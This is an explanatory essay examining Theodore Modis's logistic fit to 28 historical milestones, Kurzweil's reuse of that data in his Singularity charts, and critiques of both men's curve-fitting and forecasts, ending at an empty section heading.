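# Theodore Modis's logistic forecast of complexity and the milestone data in Kurzweil's Singularity charts

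## The milestone lists Modis compiled and Kurzweil reused

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis tried to measure how fast the world has been changing since the Big Bang. He collected lists of the most important events in the history of the universe, merged them into 28 milestones and examined how the gaps between them shrink towards the present. He concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990 and that comparable events would come further apart from then on. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil printed the same data but concluded that change has been speeding up since life began and will keep speeding up until it irreversibly transforms human life around 2045.

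Modis founded Growth Dynamics, a strategic forecasting consultancy, and has fitted growth curves to subjects as different as American oil production and AIDS deaths. Kurzweil is known for his inventions and his books on the future of computing. According to the publisher's biography in his later book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he has long predicted that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

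Modis and Kurzweil disagree about the shape of a curve. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal interval. In Kurzweil's example, the lily pads on a lake double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water for months, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. An S-curve, or logistic function, starts the same way but has a ceiling. Modis explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that its growth rate is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. Growth is therefore fastest at the midpoint and slows toward zero near the ceiling. A rabbit population in a fenced field follows such a curve, which is indistinguishable from an exponential early on.

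In the book's first chapter, online as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil argues for a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that evolution inherently speeds up and that technology continues biological evolution. He thinks this leads to the Singularity, a period when technological change becomes so rapid that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The term comes from mathematics, where it refers to a value that grows beyond any finite limit, but Kurzweil expects growth rates to become extremely high while staying finite. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his date of 2045 seems to rest largely on extrapolating computer hardware, plus a guess at the amount of machine computation that would disrupt society. The milestone charts instead support an earlier premise, that acceleration is very old and does not depend on any one technology.

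### How Modis built the data

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. An S-curve described them well, but critics objected that the choice of events might be biased. He then looked for lists other people had drawn up, partly by searching the Internet for phrases like "Major Events in the History of...". He kept twelve of these lists and added one of his own.

The longest list, with 47 entries, is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. The American Museum of Natural History supplied 20 events and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* 16. Paul Boyer, a biochemist and Nobel laureate, listed 25 when Modis asked him for the most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The other sources include a *Scientific American* article on the early universe, a 1991 symposium on the history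 of life, a biochemistry lecturer's web page and several works on human origins. Only Boyer and Modis answered the question directly, and Modis treated the selection of events in the other sources as indirect answers.

Modis counted 302 dates, though the lists in the paper's appendix hold 285 entries. The lists differ greatly in length and in their dates, which for the Big Bang range from 13 to 20 billion years ago. To merge them, Modis sorted the dates into a histogram whose time buckets widen as they go back in time. He chose the widths so that each bucket held one cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as the date of one of 28 "canonical milestones". The table gives eight of them, with the dates he printed in 2012.

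| No. | Main events in the cluster | Years before 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big Bang | 15.5 billion |
| 3 | Origin of life on Earth, formation of the solar system | 4.0 billion |
| 9 | Asteroid collision, first primates | 55 million |
| 13 | First stone tools, first humans | 2.2 million |
| 19 | Invention of agriculture | 19,200 |
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press | 539 |
| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 |
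| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 |

Some of the dates look odd because they average over a cluster. The asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs is dated about ten million years too late. Agriculture is dated to 19,200 years ago, which is close to Sagan's figure and almost twice the 10,000 years in Modis's own list.

The lists have few events near the present. Eight of the thirteen have none from the last thousand years, apart from the closing entries "Present" and "Us" in two of them. The museum's list ends with Columbus, and another ends with Copernicus and Galileo. Boyer's ends with a "remarkable understanding of nature", which Modis dated to 100 years ago. Sagan's has one entry for the modern world, at zero years ago, which combines the spread of technology, the means of human self-destruction and the first spacecraft. Modis wrote that he added his own list partly because he needed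 data on the twentieth century, which the other authors had neglected.

Only Modis's list includes the dates "50 years ago" and "5 years ago". The 45 years between them determine the last data point on the curves he fitted, so that point depends on one person's judgement. It also has no real error bar, because Modis estimated errors from the spread of dates within a cluster and "arbitrarily" assigned the average error to clusters with a single entry.

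In 2012 Modis listed further weaknesses. He had received one list without dates and added them himself, and another consisted of his "own guesses". Both, he wrote, drew heavily on the other twelve. Some of the source material was weak, such as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list both came with dates and ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. The others covered the periods their authors specialised in, which gave the milestones uneven weight.

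### The four charts in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil's charts fill pages 17 to 20 of the book. The one on page 17, "Countdown to Singularity", plots each event's distance from the present along the bottom and the time until the next event up the side. Both axes are logarithmic, so each division stands for ten times as many years as the one before. The points, from the origin of life to the personal computer, fall roughly on a straight line. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil picked these events himself, and *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, his list of references for them, cites research papers on early rocks and microbes. Page 18 shows the same events on an ordinary time axis, where nearly all of them are bunched close to the present.

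Kurzweil uses Modis's material on page 19, where he overlays fifteen lists of events on logarithmic axes. The legend includes the original thirteen, a second Modis list labelled 2003, and one by Richard Coren, who wrote *The Evolutionary Trajectory*. A reviewer had pointed Modis to Coren's 13 "critical transitions", and Modis had used them only as a cross-check. Page 20 shows the 28 canonical milestones.

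Kurzweil credits Modis by name in the text beside the last chart, calling him a "physicist and complexity theorist", and explains in an endnote that Modis compiled the lists. The endnote contains mistakes. It gives 203 events where Modis has 302, and its thirteen itemised sources include Coren's list but omit Modis's own, so readers cannot tell from it where the two latest milestones came from.

Kurzweil uses the borrowed lists to answer the objection that he chose the events in his first chart to fit the trend. He writes in *The Six Epochs* that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He sees the same "obvious smooth acceleration" when he combines other people's lists, and he holds that Modis's clustering removes the noise and leaves the trend. He reads the charts as showing exponential growth in order and complexity.

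Kurzweil cites the 2002 paper in his endnotes and repeats its warnings about errors, but he doesn't mention there or in this passage that Modis had fitted an S-curve to these milestones, preferred it to the exponential and dated the peak to about 1990. Elsewhere, the book has a section on the S-curve of a technology's life cycle and another headed "Exponential Trends Don't Last Forever", and in the first chapter Kurzweil grants that acceleration will end once intelligence has nearly saturated the matter and energy within reach. As Modis summarises Kurzweil's position, individual technologies level off and others take over, while the overall ceiling lies so far beyond the Singularity that it makes no practical difference. This answers the objection that growth must stop one day, but not Modis's claim that the milestones had already reached the midpoint.

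### Whether the lists show real acceleration

Both men assume that milestones crowd towards the present because change really did speed up. There are reasons to doubt it.

From the Big Bang to the transistor, each canonical milestone is on average a little less than half as far from the year 2000 as the one before it. Modis's buckets would tend to produce this spacing, because they widen steadily into the past and each holds one milestone. Modis defended the widths by saying he had based them on clusters he saw when he first plotted the dates on several ordinary scales. The buckets make the pattern more regular, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since the separate lists on Kurzweil's page 19 show the same slope without them.

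Three of the lists, with 60 entries between them, deal only with the ancestry of humans and other primates. The listed events become more frequent over the last few million years partly because these authors were interested in one lineage and traced it in more detail as it came closer to us.

Another objection concerns the logarithmic axes. The journalist Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), noticed that the line on page 17 stops some decades short of the present, and he extended it. On the extended chart the time to the next event shrinks to almost nothing, which would put the Singularity "right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". Kurzweil replied by email that a plot with two logarithmic axes cannot validly be extended, and that the time axis has to be linear to do so.

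Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, took the point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Such a chart measures time back from the day it is drawn, and its line always heads towards that day. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the Singularity would have seemed due that year.

The canonical dates support Kelly. On a line of this slope, each gap between milestones covers a roughly constant share of the time left before the present. Measured back from 2000, the gaps from the invention of writing onward each cover between 41 and 63 percent of the remaining time, except the last, between the transistor and the Internet, which covers 90 percent. Franklin's chart would have looked much like Kurzweil's, because dropping everything after 1800 and measuring back from that year gives similar shares. They run from 45 to 73 percent, except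 for the last gap, between the Renaissance and the industrial revolution, which covers 93 percent.

In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and agreed with Kelly's reasons for thinking so. He added that equal steps on a logarithmic chart can have very unequal effects. Only a few thousand scientists noticed when the early Internet doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, but it was changing the world by the time it doubled from 10 million to 20 million. This fairly answers the idea that every moment on the curve is like every other, but the milestone charts still can't date anything, so Kurzweil needs his hardware trends for that.

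The word "exponential" also does not fit the charts. A straight line with this slope on two logarithmic axes represents hyperbolic growth, which, unlike exponential growth, reaches an infinite rate at a finite date. The journal article *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* credits Kurzweil with being among the first to arrange evolutionary shifts along a hyperbolic curve. The equation for such a curve has a true mathematical singularity, but Kurzweil himself does not expect anything to become infinite.

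The most fundamental doubt is about memory. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a timeline in which the intervals between great events keep halving and converge around 2040, but he warned readers against it. He noted that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence himself, and that Kurzweil's historians are also all contemporaries and may share this bias. He added that a historian in 1525 could have taken Western book printing (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years later, and predicted that history would converge around 1540.

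Schmidhuber suggests that people and their history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much as the period from four to eight. He repeated the idea a year later in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007). If he is right, lists of events will fall on Kurzweil's line even if the pace of events never changed. Modis found one milestone for every halving of the distance to the present, which is also the pattern this rule would produce. The charts alone therefore cannot distinguish real acceleration from a bias in how people record the past. Evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgment of what matters would do better. Kurzweil mentions some in the same chapter, noting that within a decade of the World Wide Web's beginnings, a quarter of the population of advanced countries was using it.

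Modis had a similar doubt about his own data. At the end of the 2012 chapter, he asked whether there might be no acceleration. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the Internet was. He wrote that the fading of old events "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

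Modis (2025) reprinted the passage in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, noting that he had got it into the 2012 book over the editor's "vehement objections". This time he answered it, arguing that the most important milestones are likely to survive the passage of time. His forecasts, by then based on a revised list of 14 milestones, depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, which he considered too short a period for anything that important to have been forgotten. He thought it equally unlikely that a milestone from recent decades has gone unnoticed, because people saw the importance of the Internet and AI at once.

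This deals with events that people forget or overlook, but not with recent events that they overrate, which was the point of the Facebook story. Recognizing an event instantly doesn't prevent people from overrating it. A short window doesn't help much either, since Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 needed only about eighty years of events to see history converging.

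## How Modis measured complexity and fitted two curves

The dates of milestones don't show how much each one changed. Modis wanted to measure that change as complexity, though he admitted in 2002 that nobody had a satisfactory definition of the term or a practical way to measure it. To get around this, he borrowed an idea from evolutionary biology. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had argued that evolution consists of long periods of stasis between short bursts of change. Modis applied this pattern to the whole history of the universe. In his model, each milestone adds complexity, and the system then stays as it is until the next one.

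### From gaps to complexity

A milestone's importance, as Modis defined it, depends on the complexity it adds and on the length of the stasis that follows:

Importance = complexity added × time to the next milestone

He then assumed that all his milestones are equally important. Importance becomes a constant, I, and the complexity of each milestone follows from the dates alone:

Complexity added by milestone i = I ÷ (years from milestone i to milestone i + 1)

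Milestone 27 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) is dated 50 years before 2000, and milestone 28 (the Internet and the human genome) 5 years before. The gap is 45 years, so with I set to 1, milestone 27 adds 1/45, or 0.022. The units are arbitrary and only the ratios matter. Milestone 28 has no value because nobody knew when milestone 29 would come, so the 28 dates give 27 data points.

Some of the ratios are hard to believe. The origin of life comes 1.9 billion years before the next milestone, the first cells with nuclei. The formula therefore implies that the milestone that includes the transistor added about 42 million times as much complexity as the origin of life did. This ratio follows from the spacing of the milestones, and only the definition supports treating it as a ratio of complexity. The definition also makes each milestone's complexity depend on what happens afterwards.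 If the Internet had arrived in 1970, the transistor would have added more than twice as much complexity, even though the transistor itself would have been the same.

The results also depend on how finely the list divides events. LePoire (2023) notes in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation* that most of the matter around us formed in the first three minutes after the Big Bang. Modis put quarks, protons and atoms into the same milestone as the Big Bang. If he had listed the end of those three minutes as a separate milestone, the Big Bang would have scored about 175,000 on the scale where the transistor scores 0.022, and complexity would peak at the beginning of time.

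Eric Chaisson's measure of complexity, the usable energy that flows through each unit of mass, also has problems. LePoire objects that computers use far more power than the 20 watts of a human brain but are less complex, and that the measure makes stars more complex than the galaxies that contain them. These objections are possible only because Chaisson's measure describes the objects themselves. Modis's numbers describe the spacing between milestones in a list, so there is no separate property of a milestone such as the transistor to check them against.

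In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis calls the spacing of innovations a "useful proxy" for the rate at which complexity arises, and calls the method a heuristic. This doesn't affect the forecasts, because the formula converts gaps into complexity and later converts complexity back into gaps. But it weakens his reason for expecting a ceiling. In 2002 he argued that complexity breeds more complexity, as rabbits breed rabbits, but that too much of it is harmful because a network with too many connections adapts badly. That argument is about complex systems and doesn't obviously apply to how often historians find something worth listing.

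### Equal importance

The formula works only if importance is constant, and Modis gave two arguments that it is. He cited Pareto's rule, by which 20 percent of the items in a collection account for 80 percent of the total, to argue that a list of only the greatest milestones still captures most of the change. He also argued that very important milestones are "by definition" of comparable importance, because their average importance is high and the spread around it is relatively small.

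Pareto's rule in fact suggests that the milestones are unequal in importance. Where the rule holds throughout a collection, it also holds within the top fifth, so a few items there far outweigh the rest. If the importance of the 28 milestones followed the rule, five or six of them would account for about 80 percent of the total. Modis now calls equal importance a simplification, and defends it by saying that he selected each milestone for having transformed later human development. Meeting that criterion makes every milestone important, but not equally important.

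At the last data point, a twofold difference in importance is enough to matter. If milestone 27 was twice as important as the others, its complexity is 0.044 instead of 0.022, which moves it from well below the exponential curve to above it. Doubling its importance would not be unreasonable. By Modis's rule, a milestone that combines several events has their combined importance, and his full entry for this one also includes the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik.

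### Two curves through 27 points

Modis plotted complexity against milestone number instead of calendar time, because the recent milestones are too crowded for any exponential or logistic function of time to describe them. He then fitted two curves, where x is the milestone number:

Exponential: complexity = e^(ax + b), with a = 0.7554 and b = −23.749

Logistic life cycle: complexity = Ma ÷ [(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀))) × (1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))], with a = 0.7735, M = 0.1375 and x₀ = 27.89

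The first curve rises by a factor of 2.13 at every milestone. The second starts almost the same, then levels off and falls. It is the growth rate of an S-curve with ceiling M and peaks at the S-curve's midpoint, x₀. Milestone 27 is dated 1950 and milestone 28 is dated 1995, so milestone number 27.89 corresponds to 1990.

Modis compared the fits using chi-square, which divides each point's distance from the curve by the point's error bar, squares the results and adds them up. If the curve and error bars are correct, the sum should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of adjustable constants. Chi-square was 28.3 with 25 degrees of freedom for the exponential and 20.2 with 24 for the logistic. Modis reported these as confidence levels of 30 and 70 percent.

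The 30 percent means that if the exponential were true, random scatter would produce a fit this bad or worse about three times in ten. The 70 percent has the same meaning for the logistic. These percentages are not the odds that each curve is the true one, and they add up to 100 only by coincidence. Statisticians usually reject a curve when the figure falls below 5 percent, so neither curve is close to being rejected.

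Comparing the two curves directly gives Modis more support. The exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the test is whether the logistic's extra constant improves the fit enough to justify including it. The constant lowers chi-square by 8.1, and a drop that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the exponential were true. The logistic therefore clearly fits better, but only if the error bars are right.

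### How much depends on the last gap

The two curves coincide for most of history. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, acknowledges that they describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point, which lies below the exponential. He notes that the trend begins to depart from an exponential only after milestone 23, the fall of Rome and the invention of zero. The earlier milestones, which span billions of years, therefore provide almost no evidence about which curve is right.

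The most recent point is the 45-year gap between the transistor and the Internet. The logistic fit gives about 42 years for this gap, and the exponential fit gives about 29. Its error bar is one of those Modis assigned by convention, and the comparison between the two fits is sensitive to it. Doubling the error bar would cut the point's contribution to chi-square to a quarter.

Adding the personal computer to Modis's list would also change how the milestones compare with the exponential fit. Kurzweil's own list puts the personal computer 14 years before the World Wide Web. Placing it 14 years before the Internet in Modis's list splits the 45-year gap into gaps of 31 and 14 years, close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential fit gives.

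The data contain no decline. The last two gaps are 50 and 45 years, so milestones were still coming slightly faster, and the peak at 27.89 lies beyond the last data point. The logistic picks up a flattening, and similar ones had happened before. On Modis's dates, the gaps on either side of the fall of Rome were 997 and 901 years, the same ratio as 50 to 45, but the next gap was 316 years. Gaps of 11.9 and 11.5 million years in the evolution of the apes were followed by one of 2.9 million.

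Modis also saw this pattern. He drew seven small S-curves through the data by eye, each covering a period of crowding followed by one of roughly regular spacing. He placed the end of the latest curve around 1900 and described the twentieth century as a time of fast but fairly constant change. He expected the next step to go down, but he based this on the large curve, and each of the six earlier plateaus had led to a step up.

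Modis also gave no margin of error for the midpoint. Shifting it by one milestone would move the peak from 1990 to about 1945 or 2029.

As a cross-check, Modis fitted the same function to Richard Coren's 13 events and got a midpoint around 1860. He called this "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990, given how coarse Coren's list is, but conceded that it must be fortuitous. Coren's last two events, printing and digital electronics, are 500 years apart, and the midpoint falls somewhere between them. The correlation is 0.9996, but a curve with three adjustable constants can fit so few points closely. Modis (2007) recalls suggesting to Cesare Marchetti, who had long worked with such curves, that anything that grows will fit a logistic. Marchetti agreed: "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis commented that establishing a natural law takes a little more than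 that.

### When the next milestones fall due

Each curve gives a complexity value for milestone 28 and each later milestone, and the formula converts these values back into waiting times. The waiting times below come from the 2002 paper and the dates from the 2024 paper, whose exponential values differ slightly.

| Milestone | Logistic: years after the previous one | Logistic: date | Exponential: years after the previous one | Exponential: date |
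|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 38 | 2033 | 13.4 | 2009 |
| 30 | 45 | 2078 | 6.3 | 2015 |
| 31 | 69 | 2146 | 3.0 | 2018 |
| 32 | 124 | 2270 | 1.4 | 2020 |
| 33 | 245 | 2515 | 0.7 | 2021 |

In 2002 Modis dated the next milestone to 2038, but his formula gives 2033. The formula counts the first wait, 38 years, from milestone 28, which he dated to 1995. He had labelled the waits "years from now" and counted from 2000. In his 2020 update he gave the date as about 2033, without changing the curve.

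He also had a common-sense argument against the exponential. The gaps between its milestones shrink so fast that after 25 years milestones as important as the Internet would arrive five days apart, and people alive in 2026 would have seen "all the change that can ever take place". This is a good reason to think that the exponential must fail at some point, but it doesn't show that it failed in 1990, because a logistic with a later midpoint would also avoid this absurd result.

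Because the logistic curve is symmetric and its midpoint is now, Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life, with another 15 billion years to go. The curve is symmetric in milestone number, and this makes it symmetric in years too, because the gaps between milestones are the inverse of complexity and so mirror each other if the complexities do.

The main problem is that a logistic curve has no end, so the gaps between milestones keep lengthening forever and none is the last. Modis got his 15 billion years by assuming that the end mirrors the first milestone on his list. In 2024 he remarked that starting the list with the solar system instead would hardly change the curves, and that the midpoint would then roughly match the middle of the sun's life. But under the same assumption, changing the first milestone would also change the predicted end.

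There is also evidence against Modis's "bold hypothesis" that one law covers everything since the Big Bang. According to *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024), cosmic evolution slowed down for the first few billion years. Modis's list could not have shown this slowdown because it has only two milestones from before the solar system.

### The same dates on a calendar axis

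Modis's "exponential" is exponential only in milestone number. Each gap is 0.47 of the one before, so the gaps after milestone 28 approach a limit about 25 years away, even if there are infinitely many milestones. At every milestone, the time left until that limit is the next gap divided by 0.53. The frequency of milestones therefore equals about 1.89 divided by the years left, which is hyperbolic growth. The limit falls in 2020 counting from 1995, or in 2025 counting from 2000.

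In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire writes the two alternatives as equations. In the accelerating version, a quantity y grows at the rate ky², so doubling y quadruples its growth rate. In the logistic version, it grows at the rate ky(1 − y), where 1 is the ceiling on y. He thinks one can read Modis's milestones either way.

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at HSE University in Moscow, fitted the accelerating version to the milestones directly. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, takes Modis's dates as Kurzweil used them, without the Big Bang, and plots one divided by each gap. These are Modis's complexity values with I set to 1, but Korotayev calls them a rate of development, in milestones per year. In the year t, the best fit is:

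Rate = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − t)^1.003

The curve accounts for 99.89 percent of the variation, while an exponential in calendar time accounts for only 27.55 percent.

He then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. It has twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc, and shares no source with Modis's. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, had proposed that the sequence obeys a scaling law, in which each phase is shorter than the last by a constant factor. Korotayev's fit to this list is almost the same as the first one:

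Rate = 1.886 ÷ (2027 − t)^1.01

This time the curve accounts for 99.91 percent of the variation. Korotayev had "lots of complaints" about how both men chose and dated their events, and says he began to take their work seriously only after seeing how closely the two equations agreed.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the rates range over eight powers of ten and even a large miss hardly shows on that scale. For example, Modis's dates put 1.65 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while Korotayev's curve gives 1.07 million. The singularity date depends on the last few gaps, because a limit of 2004 fits the Stone Age events as well as a limit of 2029. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports that Panov had calculated 2004 from his own list by assuming that each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Independent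 sources could still share a bias. If Schmidhuber is right about how people record the past, any such list will give an exponent close to 1 and a limit not long after its author's time.

Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign that acceleration is about to give way to a long slowdown, which he thinks began some decades ago, and not as the date of a singularity. He compares it to world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population had followed a hyperbola for almost two thousand years, one that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. But population growth left the hyperbola in the early 1970s and has been slowing down since. Korotayev links the two cases by a feedback in which more people make more inventions, and inventions allow more people to live.

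This brings Korotayev close to Modis, but he bases the slowdown on population figures, while the milestones follow his hyperbola to the end of the list. On that curve, the gap after the transistor should be a little under 40 years. The observed gap of 45 years is much closer to this than to the 29 years given by Modis's exponential, although Korotayev chose 2029 to fit the data. A curve that never slows down therefore accounts for most of the shortfall that led Modis to prefer the logistic.

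## Modis's wider case against a Singularity

Modis also had arguments against a Singularity that do not rely on the milestones. In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. In his review, *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis called Kurzweil's approach "para-science" and admitted that he had got fed up and stopped reading around page 150. He expanded the review into his 2012 chapter. The same volume also printed responses from Kurzweil and from Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who coined the term "technological singularity" in a 1993 essay.

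### Which Singularity Modis rejects

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity". It places Kurzweil under "accelerating change", in which technology grows exponentially or faster. Under "infinite progress", the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date, which few people, if any, consider plausible. Under "inflexion point", growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Sandberg cites Modis's 2002 paper as an example of this last meaning. By this classification, Modis himself believes in a singularity, since he places the inflexion point around 1990.

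Modis's case is partly against infinite progress. In the 2012 chapter, he equated the "infinite change" at the end of the exponential fit with the "Singularity". Any ceiling on progress rules out infinite change, but Kurzweil doesn't predict it either. To refute Kurzweil, Modis has to show that accelerating change will end before it transforms human life, which requires knowing how high the ceiling is.

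### How far the ceiling is above the "knee"

Modis's premise is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Kurzweil agrees, and Sandberg gives a physical reason. Even a civilisation that spreads at the speed of light reaches a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, so growth that needs resources must eventually fall behind any exponential. He adds that it is less obvious whether knowledge or culture has an upper limit.

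Kurzweil writes that exponential trends have a "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, and that many technologies are now near it. Modis objected that a curve growing at a constant percentage rate has no knee. He drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He still used the knee to estimate how much growth remains.

The estimate starts from the gap between an S-curve and the exponential it resembles early on. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by p ÷ (1 − p). At 13 percent of the ceiling the gap is 15 percent, which Modis considered too large for anyone to confuse the two curves. He took this as the latest possible point for the knee, which puts the ceiling about 7 times higher than the knee. For the earliest point, he argued that a process below about 10 percent of its final size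 cannot seriously affect society, just as a small seedling may still be eaten by rabbits. He then looked at where the knee had fallen in three real trends. The table gives the knee's height as a share of the ceiling in the 2006 review and in the 2012 chapter.

| Trend | 2006 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% or 8% | 8% |
| US oil production (cumulative) | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per Intel processor | 3% | 12.5% |
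| Growth left above the knee | less than 30 times, rounded up to 100 | at most 14 times |

The figures depend on where Modis chose to place the knee. In 2006 he dated the population explosion to either 1950 or the seventeenth century, which accounts for the 28 and 8 percent figures. For transistors he first allowed five more doublings and later three. The figures also depend on his choice of a 15 percent threshold. Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, used the same formula with a threshold of 25 percent, which puts the ceiling at only 5 times the level at the knee. A threshold of 1 percent would put it at 101 times that level.

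The calculation also assumes that the trend has started to bend. If it hasn't, the ceiling could be at any height. Modis recognised this in the 2013 paper when discussing China and India, whose output per person still looked exponential. He thought it unrealistic to calculate error margins for their ceilings, though he still expected the ceilings to be between 5 and 10 times the current level.

One of the fits in the 2012 chapter contradicts the 10 percent rule. Modis estimated a ceiling for world population of roughly 9 or 10 billion from twentieth-century data, but 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent, from two thousand years of data. The 6 billion people alive in 2000 were 0.3 percent of that second ceiling, yet they had clearly had a serious impact on the world.

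The premise that every exponential ends doesn't give a date for the slowdown. In the 2006 review, Modis applied his factor of 100 to the milestones and found that they would start to slow around 2020, about thirty years later than in his own fit. He called the two estimates "in good agreement considering the crudeness of the methods" and concluded only that the slowdown would most likely begin between then and 2045.

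### Successive S-curves

In his response to Modis, Kurzweil accused him of attacking a straw man. The law of accelerating returns, he wrote, is about the capacity and price-performance of information technologies. Each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over when its improvement levels off. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until that stopped working, then turned to transistors and later to integrated circuits. Meanwhile, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys grew exponentially or faster for more than a century. Kurzweil estimated that physics allows computing to improve by a further factor of trillions, and pointed out that it had already improved by that much.

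Modis had questioned this measure, which divides processor performance by price, in his review. He thought performance and price each follow their own S-curve. Depending on the two curves, the ratio could grow more slowly than an exponential, so he wanted forecasters to fit them separately first. Kurzweil answered with data up to 2008, which showed no slowdown.

In the 2012 chapter, Modis also responds to the idea of successive S-curves, arguing that they trace a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves form a single S-curve. Kurzweil called this irrelevant. He also accepts an ultimate limit, so the argument doesn't contradict him, and it supports Modis only if Modis can tell how close the larger curve is to its ceiling.

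Modis believed that the smaller curves show how close the large curve is to its end. In his model they last longest in the middle of the large curve and get shorter towards its end. A worker who loads computers onto trucks could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted if the product names change three times as often as they used to. Modis applied the rule to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest and its successor, Vista, only 57 percent as long, so he expected Windows to reach the end of its growth by the late 2020s. But more than six years then passed between Windows 10 in 2015 and Windows 11 in 2021, which is longer than XP had lasted.

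A more basic problem with the rule is that product cycles also get shorter when progress speeds up. Modis himself treats shrinking gaps between milestones as a sign of faster change. To tell exhaustion from acceleration, the worker would also need to know whether each new computer brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

American oil production shows that a new S-curve can begin after an old one seems nearly complete. Modis's curve for cumulative production implies that yearly output keeps falling after its peak. Fracking reversed the decline, and in 2018 output passed the record set in 1970.

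### R-squared and the American economy

Kurzweil prints R-squared, a measure of correlation, on his charts as evidence that the trends are exponential. Modis objected that a high correlation doesn't mean a curve fits. Two rising straight lines are perfectly correlated even if one is almost flat and the other almost vertical. The objection is sound and applies equally to Korotayev's hyperbola.

Modis's example was inflation-adjusted US GDP, which Kurzweil had plotted as an exponential. The exponential fit had a chi-square of 3250 and a logistic fit had 1112, but a good fit to about 80 yearly values would have a chi-square near 80. The logistic therefore fits better than the exponential but still poorly, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. In the 2013 paper, Modis gave a margin of error for a similar fit to real GDP per person. Even with more than 80 years of data, the 90 percent interval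 for the midpoint ran from 1991 to 2020.

In his 2012 chapter, Modis forecast that growth would "progressively slow down" from 2013 onward. On an S-curve with its midpoint in 2013, the economy would grow by the same amount in the eleven years after 2013 as in the eleven years before. According to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), the economy grew by an average of $304 billion a year from 2002 to 2013 and $499 billion a year from 2013 to 2024, in 2017 dollars. The financial crisis lowered the first figure, but growth from 1991 to 2002, at about $403 billion a year, was also smaller than growth from 2013 to 2024.

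Modis's forecast does better when growth is measured in percentages. GDP growth averaged about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, which is higher than the 1.9 percent of the previous eleven years but lower than the average of 3.1 percent since 1947 reported in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Modis was right that the economy had fallen below its post-war exponential, but the further slowdown he predicted has not happened. Growth was 2.1 percent in 2025, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPCA)* (2026). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 4.3 percent for the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second.

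In the 2013 paper, Modis made the bolder forecast that growth in GDP per person, unadjusted for inflation, would fall to 1.1 percent by 2020 and 0.5 percent by 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, total GDP measured this way grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent, and population growth explains only a small part of the difference.

Kurzweil replied that GDP is not an information technology and has nothing to do with his thesis. That makes it odd that he plotted GDP in his book, but it also means that a slowdown in GDP would not have refuted him.

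### Internet users and transistors

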